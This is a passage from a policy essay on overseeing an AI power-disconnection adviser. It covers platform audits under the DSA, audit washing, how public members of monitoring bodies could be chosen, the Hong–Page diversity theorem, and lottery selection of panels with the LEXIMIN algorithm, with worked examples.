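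Those tests were often thin. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion after reporting that the platform could tell minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or error rate. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked the evidence to check whether users' settings had worked throughout the year, and reached a negative conclusion. If admitting gaps in the evidence keeps leading to worse results, auditors and platforms will learn to leave out their doubts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found similar unevenness in how auditors assessed the disclosure of paid promotion by influencers. They passed all eight platforms, although they understood the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*,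 examined the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor in the first year to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed risks to society. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on managing these risks, partly on the ground that the European Commission was already investigating the matter, and then hired BDO. BDO followed industry guidance and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission had an open investigation. Auditors of four other platforms had withheld opinions for the same reason in the first year. The Commission has since fined one of those platforms, AliExpress, €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or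 counterfeit products.

Auditors have a reason for this practice, since the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. But the practice removes the second opinion on the duties most in doubt. An infrastructure regulator should require the auditor to report its test results even during an investigation, and to state separately that the regulator may know more.

Only the Commission can make a platform act on an auditor's findings. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub's protection of minors inadequate for the second year running, and that the company again refused to introduce age checks across the site. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules, but it based that decision on its own investigation, so the fine is not evidence that audits lead to penalties.

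### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Critics argue that weak audits do harm by making poor systems look safe, which some call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues found examples among the New York audits. One vendor presented its audit as ensuring freedom from bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect. The risk is greater in infrastructure, because a regulator with few staff may move a company with a clean report to the bottom of its inspection list.

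The opposing argument is that even a bad audit leaves a record that somebody else can check. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations because the 32 companies had posted something to examine and researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had tracked those companies down. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first platform reports a step forward in accountability and transparency, and Tech Policy Press has since built a public, searchable library of them. Wright and colleagues add that an audit forces an employer to ask what its software does and whether the employer needs it. One employer in their survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

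The reply is persuasive only where outsiders can recalculate the results in the record. The New York audits are shallow, but many include counts of applicants, so Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing data might change the results. The platform audits cover far more, but outsiders have to accept a claim of "reasonable accuracy" because the detailed procedures may be in confidential annexes. Records also have to remain available, and some New York employers erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, which is why Gerchick and colleagues want a central public archive.

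Much of the detail about infrastructure must stay secret, so the public will often be unable to recalculate an audit's results. Someone with access to the full report has to do it for them, and the regulator should keep every version of the report for that purpose. Until such rechecks are routine, a first audit of the adviser should carry no seal or pass mark and should not shield the company from liability. It can still be useful, because the next auditor can retest a specific result such as "seven of 24", which is not possible with a statement like "the company has appropriate controls".

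## Whether monitoring bodies need members of the public

Someone reading a full audit report on the public's behalf will find questions that no auditor can settle. A monitoring body is any standing board, commission or panel that reviews how operators run their systems. A public member sits on such a body to represent users or residents, not the industry or the state. People who want public members tend to make three claims without separating them: that society owes representation to those who bear the risk, that representation improves oversight, and that it makes people more willing to accept decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, since residents could deserve seats on a panel even if they never found a fault.

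### A value choice inside a software setting

For simplicity, suppose the disconnection adviser were programmed only to minimise unserved load, the electricity that customers wanted and did not get. The grid operator orders a cut of 50 megawatts. The company can disconnect district A, which is using 50 megawatts, district B, which is using 54, or district C, which is using 57. The adviser will choose A, and if the loads are the same each time, it will choose A for all 14 orders.

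The supplier can prevent this by adding a penalty of *w* megawatts to a district's score for each time it has already lost power. In the table, ties go to the district that comes first in the alphabet.

| Penalty *w* | Cuts in A | Cuts in B | Cuts in C | Extra load cut, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7% |

If a patient on a home ventilator lives in district A, even the most equal of these settings cuts power to the ventilator five times. Exempting all of district A would give districts B and C seven cuts each and raise the extra load disconnected to 11 percent.

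An engineer can calculate every number here, but cannot calculate how much extra electricity it is worth losing so that the same district is not always left without power. The company kept the supplier's default, probably because the choice looked like another technical setting.

### What the people at risk can claim

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that people who bear a risk should help decide how to distribute it, alongside those who create it. They regard this participation as a democratic good even if it does not improve the decisions.

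This claim is too broad as a general rule. Airline passengers bear the risk of a badly designed aircraft, yet few people think passengers should sit with the engineers who certify it. But passengers all want the same thing from those engineers, whereas districts A and B want different values of *w*. The claim is therefore strong for settings like *w*, which divide a burden between people who cannot switch to another network, but weak for the load estimates, because every district benefits when those are right.

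Even a strong claim to representation does not settle who should represent the public. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. Formal representatives have authority because people chose them or can hold them to account. Descriptive representatives resemble the people they represent, and symbolic ones stand for them, as a flag stands for a country. Substantive representatives act in people's interests and remain responsive to them, so they owe an explanation when they go against those people's wishes. Pitkin thought this last meaning was closest to what representing involves.

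These meanings can favor different candidates for the same seat. A resident with a home ventilator resembles the patients at risk but may never speak to another patient. A healthy lawyer from a patients' charity may know hundreds of cases and have to report back to members. Neither has authority from the 35 residents on the adviser's first circuit who never registered their equipment, because nobody knows who those residents are. A monitoring body that wants to represent them first has to look for them.

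### Elected governments as representatives

Ministers and legislators have a stronger formal claim to represent the public than any public member of a monitoring body. They answer to all voters and can lose office, while a public member may answer to nobody. If a legislature has already decided how to share out power cuts, a panel that revises the decision reduces voters' control over it.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, participation by the people (input) and effective results for the people (output). In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added a third, throughput, which concerns the process between input and output. It covers how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation that process is. Public members of a monitoring body contribute mainly to throughput. In *Is there a deficit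 of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for input or output, which would rule out using a residents' panel in place of a decision by elected representatives.

A panel can still be needed after the election, because voters choose between whole programmes and no candidate has campaigned on the value of *w*. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that voters have most influence while a legislature is writing a law and least when officials and companies settle what it means in practice, because companies attend those meetings and voters do not. The law as enforced is then weaker than the law as written. On this account, the public member's job is to defend what the legislature decided.

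That answer is good where the legislature has set a broad aim, such as protecting vulnerable customers, and left the details to others, but poor where the law already fixes the order in which customers are disconnected. It is also weaker for a city-owned utility, because customers can vote out the council that runs it.

### Operator, regulator and public interest group

The argument that outsiders make oversight work better is that they can guard against capture without making cooperation harder. An inspector who has known a control room for ten years will accept a sensible repair that does not quite match the rulebook, but will also find it awkward to prosecute the company. Rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, tripartism, is to let a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part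 in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

They build on a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised for pollution control. A plant that looks for the best way to cut pollution, under a regulator that allows some flexibility, spends $2 million and removes 100 tons of sulphur. If the plant does the legal minimum and the regulator insists on every rule, the plant spends $3 million and removes only 75 tons. But each side can gain by exploiting the other. A plant that evades a flexible regulator spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the regulator turns strict on a cooperative plant, the plant spends $4 million and removes 125 tons.

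The table shows these outcomes as points from 0 to 3 for the case of the incomplete register of medical equipment. Each cell lists the operator's points first, then the regulator's.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator repairs the register** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Operator only files paperwork** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the operator and the regulator met only once, then whatever the other did, the operator would score more by filing paperwork and the regulator by enforcing, so each would end up with 1 point. But they meet every year. An operator that evades by filing paperwork gains one point this year and loses one in each later year that the regulator responds by enforcing. If the operator cares enough about those later years, it repairs the register.

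Capture removes the threat of enforcement. Suppose the regulator now gives weight *α* to the operator's points and 1 − *α* to its own. If the operator only files paperwork, staying flexible is worth 3*α* to the regulator and enforcing is worth 1, so the regulator does not enforce when *α* exceeds 1/3.

Some sympathy for the operator is useful because it discourages the regulator from enforcing pointless rules against an operator that has made the repair. Enforcing them is worth 3(1 − *α*) to the regulator and staying flexible is worth 2, so the regulator prefers to stay flexible once *α* passes 1/3. With these numbers, a regulator that sympathetic is also unwilling to punish an operator that hasn't made the repair.

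A group that does not share the regulator's sympathy for the operator can supply the missing threat of enforcement. If the operator evades the rules, the group scores 1 if it goes to court and 0 if nobody enforces them, so the operator has to win over the group as well as the regulator. Suppose the repair costs $600,000 and lobbying costs $250,000 for each body the operator wins over. Winning over the regulator alone, or the regulator and one group for $500,000, is cheaper than the repair. With a second group, lobbying costs $750,000, and the repair is cheaper.

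Ayres and Braithwaite also rely on competition between groups. If a group's leaders become too lenient with the operator, its members can replace them or a rival group can ask for the seat.

### When the third player fails

The calculation assumes that winning over a group costs as much as winning over a regulator. A small charity that depends on a $20,000 grant from the network company may keep quiet to avoid losing it. Two such groups would raise the cost of capture from $250,000 to only $290,000.

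A group without information can do harm. If it cannot tell whether the operator has repaired the register, its best choice is to sue every time, which scores 3 points instead of 2 against an honest operator and 1 instead of 0 against an evasive one. An operator that expects a lawsuit either way will file paperwork, which scores 1, rather than make the repair, which scores 0. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some groups are zealous, but they think exclusion is a large part of the reason. Groups settle for symbolic victories when they cannot win real improvements. A group has a reason to show restraint if it can see the records and expects to negotiate again next year.

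Secrecy is a particular problem in infrastructure. Competition between groups works only if ordinary members can find out what their leaders agreed to, but a group that signs a confidentiality agreement about the grid cannot tell them. Even if the group could publish its own verdict on the public statement, a rival group could not show it was wrong.

There may also be no suitable group to represent the public. Ayres and Braithwaite expect to find one for most business regulation, because legislatures seldom pass laws against business interests unless some group has pushed for them. Few places have passed any law on the performance of infrastructure AI, so their reasoning gives little reason to expect such a group here. They concede that the weaker party gains nothing from tripartism without information and a power base, and they want the state to pay for technical help.

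The game also leaves out incompetence. The register was probably incomplete because nobody at the company had thought about who was missing, not because the company had calculated that an incomplete register was cheaper. If so, a patients' group would be useful because it knew about the unregistered residents, and it would not need to threaten anyone.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical, and the one statistical study they discuss at length provides evidence against it. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints.

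A broader criticism is that people who are already organised will take these seats. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. In the disconnection example, business associations and homeowners' groups have staff who can attend a meeting on a weekday afternoon. The unregistered residents have no such staff, and they might do worse with an organised rival in the room than with a regulator alone.

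Ayres and Braithwaite partly accept this. They expect many groups to have private interests, and would even let car rental firms argue for car quality, because they want a group that can contest a decision, even if it does not speak for everyone. This works when the group wants the same thing as the public, as rental firms do on car quality, but not when a gain for one district is a loss for another. Those decisions need members who do not come from organised groups, and a lottery is one way to choose them.

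### What the diversity theorem supports

Some advocates of public members cite a mathematical result. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly chosen team beat a team of the best individual performers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore made the result central to her argument that democracies reach better decisions.

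The original evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, with higher points standing for better answers. Each problem solver was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This solver looks 12 steps ahead and moves there if the point is higher, then tries 4 steps, then 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads to a higher point. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck.

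Across 1,000 random rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals. The random team did better 97.6 percent of the time. The best solvers tended to be alike (on one ring, all nine used both 4 and 12), so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates it with a small example. There are four answers, from *a* (worst) to *d* (best). One solver, here called Asha, can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Another, here called Ben, can only improve *b* to *c*. Asha does better on average, but two Ashas starting at *a* stop at *b*, while Asha and Ben together go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*.

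In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem assumes nearly everything it proves. Hong and Page assume that no solver always succeeds alone, that every answer except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the whole collection of solvers beats any number of copies of its best member. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, but adding the assumption that no two answers are equally good rules it out.

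The proof is hard to apply to people because of how it uses copies of the same solver. Thompson explains that, with six kinds of solver, the theorem compares fifty random draws with the best fifty out of 10,000 draws. Those best fifty will almost certainly all be copies of one solver. No monitoring body has to choose between a mixed panel and fifty identical engineers, and real engineers would divide up the work.

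Thompson reran the simulation too. Teams chosen for the greatest diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random team, so she credited randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects most of her criticisms but finds the point about randomness valuable. Grim and colleagues dispute that point. The teams they built to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones.

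But Grim and colleagues also found that random teams can lose their advantage when skill carries over from one problem to the next, a limit that matters more for control rooms. On a random ring, being good at one problem does not help with the next, so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring heights related, skill did carry over, and the best performers became something like experts. Once the heights varied smoothly enough, teams of these experts won, though narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random teams regained the lead when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

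The models support adding someone who gets stuck on different parts of a problem than the engineers do. For instance, a home-care nurse might ask about unregistered ventilators when five engineers had not. The models don't justify replacing engineers with residents, because skill at predicting the load on a circuit carries over from one winter to the next.

The theorem has no bearing on *w* because, as Romaniega points out, it assumes that all solvers rank the answers the same way. The residents of districts A and B rank them differently, and a more diverse panel would only make this disagreement clearer.

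### Faults that users noticed first

Evidence from real systems is more useful than the theorem, though there is less of it. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photos for previews seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before release and found none. Its researchers tested it again and found a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. The company largely gave up automatic cropping.

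In the 2022 study *End-User Audits*, Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining software that flags toxic comments. The participants rediscovered faults that formal audits had reported. They also raised some that had received little attention, such as the flagging of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

Outsiders could easily test both systems by uploading a photo or typing a comment, but a household cannot send test cases to the disconnection adviser. It experiences a few power cuts and can't tell whether another district had fewer. Public members could spot an unfair pattern only if the company gave them the history of cuts by district, so their right to data probably matters more than the number of seats they hold.

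People who notice a fault also need someone who has to respond. Residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about their tap water soon after the city changed its source in April 2014, and officials repeatedly told them it was safe. Residents and university researchers collected samples from more than 250 homes and found high levels of lead, but officials did not accept that there was a problem until the autumn of 2015. The case did not involve an algorithm, and residents discovered the fault without a seat on a monitoring body, but a seat with the power to demand an answer might have shortened the delay.

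Engineers can reasonably doubt that a retired teacher would add much to a discussion of load estimates. Members who cannot follow an argument have to trust whoever explains it best, often the company's staff, and they may approve a bad system because it was presented well. Explaining the basics also leaves less time to look for faults. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research tends to find that individual ability matters more than diversity for difficult technical problems, and less when a group has to estimate a quantity.

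Lay members should decide the questions that do not depend on technical skill. A teacher can understand the table of cuts in districts A, B and C in five minutes and has as much standing as an engineer to choose a row. For the remaining questions, the body can hire a technical adviser who does not work for the company. The two kinds of question are not completely separate, because whoever prepares the table decides which rows to include. If the engineers offer only *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, the panel will not see the option that treats the districts almost equally. Lay members therefore need the right to have other options calculated.

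### Whether people accept the decisions

The claim about acceptance is the only one of the three that researchers have tested directly in experiments, though not in infrastructure. In *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018), a representative sample of Americans read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing sexual harassment policies. Versions of the article differed in whether the committee was all male or half women, and in whether its decision favoured women's interests.

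Clayton and colleagues report that respondents saw all-male committees as less legitimate across policy areas, even when the decision expanded women's rights. The abstract of the full study, *All Male Panels?*, leads with the finding that women's equal presence legitimised decisions that went against women's interests.

In a later study, *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo presented more than 17,000 respondents in 12 democracies with an imaginary local council that was all male, gender-balanced without explanation, or gender-balanced because of a quota. Respondents strongly preferred the balanced councils, including those elected under quotas. This is mildly encouraging for panels that use quotas to resemble the population.

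In a Norwegian study, *The Legitimacy of Representation* (2018), Arnesen and Peters varied who made a decision, how they were selected and whether the outcome was favourable. People were more willing to accept decisions from a group of people like themselves, and from people chosen for their expertise. Resemblance also reduced the effect of an unfavourable decision on acceptance, and traditionally disadvantaged groups tended to value resemblance more than other citizens did. These results support adding residents to a body of experts, but not replacing the experts, which might lower acceptance.

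All these respondents judged imaginary decisions that did not affect them. Someone who has spent six hours in a cold flat may care much less about who sat on the panel. The experiments also told respondents about the decision-makers, whereas most electricity customers could not name any member of the bodies that oversee their network. The American and 12-country studies varied the sex of politicians, not whether a technical board included lay people.

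A network company whose panel includes residents could test whether their involvement makes its decisions more acceptable to the public. After a planned cut, it could write to every affected household to explain the decision, and mention in a random half of the letters that residents had helped set the priorities. It would need replies from about 1,600 households in each half to detect a rise in acceptance from 50 to 55 percent.

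### Participation as a show

A positive result from that test would also give the company a reason to misuse public members. If women's presence can make people accept decisions that harm women, two residents on a panel may make people accept a bad value of *w*. Adding two residents costs far less than a $600,000 repair. A company could give them a tour of the control room, thank them for their input and change nothing, and complaints might still fall. Customers would then be worse off than with no public members, because complaints are one of the few signals a regulator receives.

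The danger is real when public members have seats but no powers. Tripartism gives the public interest group the regulator's information and the right to go to court, and a public member who has neither cannot play that role. Public members of a body that oversees the adviser should at least be able to see the history of cuts by district, have alternative settings calculated, publish a dissent, and require a written answer from the company within a fixed time. If the law will not grant these powers, it is better to leave the seats empty so that customers can see that nobody represents them.

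The regulator can also check whether the powers have any effect, for example by keeping a public list of what the members asked for, how the company replied and which settings or deadlines changed. If the list shows no changes after two years, the outside auditor should find out whether the company was right to refuse every request or was ignoring the members. Until then, the company should not mention the panel in its letters to customers.

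## How public members are chosen

If a regulator creates a 12-seat board to review the disconnection adviser and gives it real powers, whoever chooses the members gains influence over them, especially if the same person can remove them. The table compares the four usual ways to choose members.

| Route | Whom the member answers to | Who can remove the member | How someone could capture the seat |
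|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** by a minister or regulator | The appointer | The appointer, by dismissal or by refusing a second term | Appoint people who rarely object, or retired industry managers |
| **Nomination** by a consumer, labour, disability or local group | The group | The group, if the rules let it recall its nominee | Fund the group, or control the list of groups that may nominate |
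| **Election** | Customers who vote | Voters, at the next election | Mobilise employees and allies when few others vote |
| **Lottery** | Nobody in particular | The organiser, for misconduct under written rules | Frame the questions and choose the experts |

Appointment is quick, and the appointer can see what experience the board lacks, such as caring for a patient on a ventilator. But the board will sometimes have to ask why the regulator overlooked a fault, which is awkward for a member who wants the regulator's support for a second term. A single fixed term removes most of this pressure, as it does for auditors.

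Groups that nominate members bring staff, files and knowledge of many cases. A nominee from the engineers' union would probably know that the night shift had stopped practising with the printed rota. The union might also oppose a good AI adviser because it threatens jobs, so the board needs nominees from groups with different interests.

Elected members have a clear duty to voters, but few people vote in elections for boards like this. Member-owned electricity cooperatives in the United States elect their directors, and turnout is often below 10 percent. If 3 percent of 800,000 households voted in a two-candidate race, just over 12,000 votes would win. A company with 4,000 employees could supply nearly all of those votes if each employee voted and persuaded two neighbours to vote the same way. Elections are also poorly suited to some of the board's decisions. Residents of districts B and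 C can outvote those of district A, and keeping the penalty *w* at zero would spare them every power cut.

A lottery prevents anyone from arranging a seat for an ally, so it is easier to influence a panel through the people who run the process. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies this as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, the lottery-chosen panels that many governments now convene. Sponsors and organisers choose the experts and set the priorities, and assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they are given. If the company asks a panel whether *w* should be 1 or 2, the panel may never discuss the register of medical equipment. A California bill, AB 2103, addresses part of the problem. According to a legislative analysis, it bars outside funders of the state's public deliberations from choosing topics or taking part.

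### What a small board misses

Even a fair draw will often leave a minority off a small board. If a group makes up a share *p* of a large population, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, the chance of having no member on a board of 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. On a panel of 30, it is about 4 percent.

| Group's share of the population | No member on a board of 6 | No member on a board of 12 | No member on a panel of 30 |
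|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The last row might describe people who depend on powered medical equipment at home. A random panel would need about 600 seats to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The problem is worse when there are several minorities to include. If five groups each make up 10 percent of the population, and belonging to one doesn't affect the chance of belonging to another, a random board of 12 will have no member from at least one group about 81 percent of the time.

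Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for juries in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, which urges the US Supreme Court to overturn a 1970 decision that let states use six jurors in criminal trials. The brief cites a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where a quarter of the people called for jury service were Black. Juries of six had no Black member 28.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for juries of twelve. The formula predicts 18 and 3 percent, so the juries of six lacked Black members more often than chance would suggest. The brief argues for one side, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

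The research in the brief also found that juries of 12 deliberated longer, raised more issues and remembered the evidence better than smaller juries, which shared speaking time more evenly. A single minority member may find it hard to hold out against everyone else. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, a randomly chosen board of 12 will have exactly one member from it about 38 percent of the time, and two or more only about 34 percent of the time.

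The regulator could divide the work between two bodies. A panel of 30 to 40 people chosen by lottery could meet every two years to choose *w* and other settings that determine how a burden is shared. It can do this from a table of power cuts, without seeing the network map. A standing board of 12 members could read confidential audits and follow up on repairs.

Rotation helps too. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how the successive panels of a permanent assembly can represent more groups than one panel. If three successive boards of 12 are each drawn afresh, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population would be missing from all three only about 2 percent of the time. But a member who joins in the third year has no vote on a setting the board chose in the first year.

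### From invitation letters to volunteers

A lottery normally starts with thousands of letters to randomly chosen people. Britain and the United States have no population register to draw names from, so organisers there generally write to random addresses. This gives someone who lives alone a better chance of getting a letter than any one of five people who share a flat. In Germany, organisers first draw municipalities and then residents, which prompted the research in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

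Most people invited to a citizens' assembly do not volunteer. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

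Volunteers differ from the population because giving up four days is harder for some people than for others. A shift worker, a parent of small children or a patient on a ventilator has more to arrange, and someone who feels unqualified may ignore the letter. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that an uncorrected panel of volunteers would probably be older and more educated than the population. In Switzerland, 44 percent of questionnaire respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49 percent of volunteers. Eleven percent of respondents placed themselves well to the political right, compared with 7 percent of volunteers. Both comparisons leave out the nine in ten people who did not answer the questionnaire, so the true gaps could be larger.

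Organisers correct for these differences with quotas. For a panel of 40, they might require between 19 and 21 women, and set similar ranges for age, education and other traits relevant to the topic. The Swiss organisers used targets and weighted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel would come close to them, which brought the share with a university-level education down to 37.5 percent.

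Quotas can only correct for characteristics that organisers ask about. The Swiss panel consisted largely of regular voters, and a quota for age does not bring in people who have given up on politics. A panel can also meet every quota and still leave out people with a particular combination of characteristics. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta and Procaccia, 2020) gives the example of young women, who may not be represented even when there are separate quotas for women and young people.

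### The draw, worked by hand

When a panel must meet several quotas, most random selections will break at least one. Older methods filled the panel one person at a time, picking at random from volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of getting a seat. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to meet the quotas while making those chances as equal as possible.

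A panel of two is small enough to work out by hand. It must have one rural and one urban member, and exactly one of them must have a degree. Six people volunteer.

| Volunteer | Home | Degree | Chance, filling one seat at a time | Chance, raising the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Urban | Yes | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Beth | Urban | Yes | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Carl | Urban | Yes | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Dina | Urban | No | 1/2 | 1/4 |
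| Emil | Rural | Yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fay | Rural | No | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Only four pairs meet both quotas: Dina with Emil, and Fay with Amir, Beth or Carl. An organiser who fills one seat at a time might start with the rural seat, because rural volunteers are scarce, and toss a coin between Emil and Fay. If Emil is picked, Dina must take the other seat. If Fay is picked, Amir, Beth and Carl are equally likely to take it, so each has an overall chance of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

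LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues built, assigns probabilities to whole panels instead. Suppose it draws Dina and Emil with probability *x* and splits the rest equally among the three pairs that include Fay. Dina and Emil each have a chance of *x*, while Amir, Beth and Carl each have (1 − *x*)/3. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance as high as possible, which happens when these two are equal, at *x* = 1/4, so each pair has a one-in-four chance. If several solutions had the same lowest chance, LEXIMIN would choose the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.

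A real pool has far too many valid panels to list. The algorithm starts with a few and calculates the fairest lottery over those. It then finds the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates, and repeats this until no other panel would help. One panel is then drawn at random from the resulting list.

Fay's chance has risen to 3/4, because LEXIMIN protects the lowest chances and does not limit the highest. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) warns that unequal chances give volunteers a reason to manipulate the process. Beth, for example, could raise her chance from 1/4 to 1/3 by claiming to live in a rural area and have no degree. Organisers can easily check an address, but they would find it harder to investigate a false claim to depend on medical equipment without intruding on patients.

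### Results on real panels

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had used before. They used data from ten real panels that six organisations had recruited in Europe and North America. The table shows four of them.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
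| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | At most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten cases, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance. In the median case, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

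The volunteers whom LEGACY nearly excluded tended to have several characteristics already common in the pool. LEXIMIN therefore mainly helps these volunteers, not the groups that are hardest to recruit. It also does nothing for people who never volunteer, and Flanigan and colleagues put typical response rates at 2 to 5 percent.

The method can make the draw easy to verify. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines in a live broadcast. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them. A regulator should copy this, because residents who distrust the company could check the draw for themselves. As another safeguard, *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing the most random lottery that the quotas allow. Because only one such lottery exists, organisers have to justify the quotas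 but make no further choices that could affect the result.

### Population share or exposure to harm

Quotas usually follow population shares, as if everyone had the same stake in the decision. For power cuts, this is doubtful. Suppose 5 percent of a power company's customers are rural, and they suffer 20 percent of all the hours without power. On a panel of 30, rural customers would get one or two seats based on their share of the population, but six based on their share of the hours without power.

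A philosophical argument supports the larger number. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* builds on the view that a fair lottery gives people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims, so someone with a stronger claim can object to an equal chance. The argument concerns who receives a scarce good, and it applies imperfectly to seats on a panel that decides how to share one. Rural customers who lose power four times as much as average have a stronger claim to be heard about power cuts, but this does not mean they should have four times the say over what everyone pays to prevent the cuts.

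Exposure is also harder to measure than population. The company can count rural outages from its meters, but if it assigned seats using its register of medical equipment, it would overlook residents who aren't on the register. Groups would also argue over whether to measure exposure in hours, money or danger to life.

*Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that a British panel on reducing energy demand had quotas for disability, occupation, political views and rural or urban residence, among other characteristics, because these influence how energy policies would affect people or how people would respond. But members had to live within 90 minutes of central Manchester, which excluded more remote households.

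The regulator could reserve two of the adviser's seats for any group whose members could die in a power cut and fill the rest by population share. Two members can support each other without being able to outvote the rest. Organisers would have to recruit for these seats separately, through clinics and the firms that supply home ventilators, because a pool of 177 volunteers would contain about one such person on average. Members would also need to be able to attend from home or send a carer.

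### What makes a seat worth having

An unpaid board will fill with people who can afford to work for nothing. If 12 members each worked 20 days a year at $400 a day, their pay would total $96,000 a year, or 12 cents for each of the 800,000 homes. In some countries extra income can reduce disability benefits, so the regulator should settle how this pay will affect members' benefits with the benefits office before it recruits anyone.

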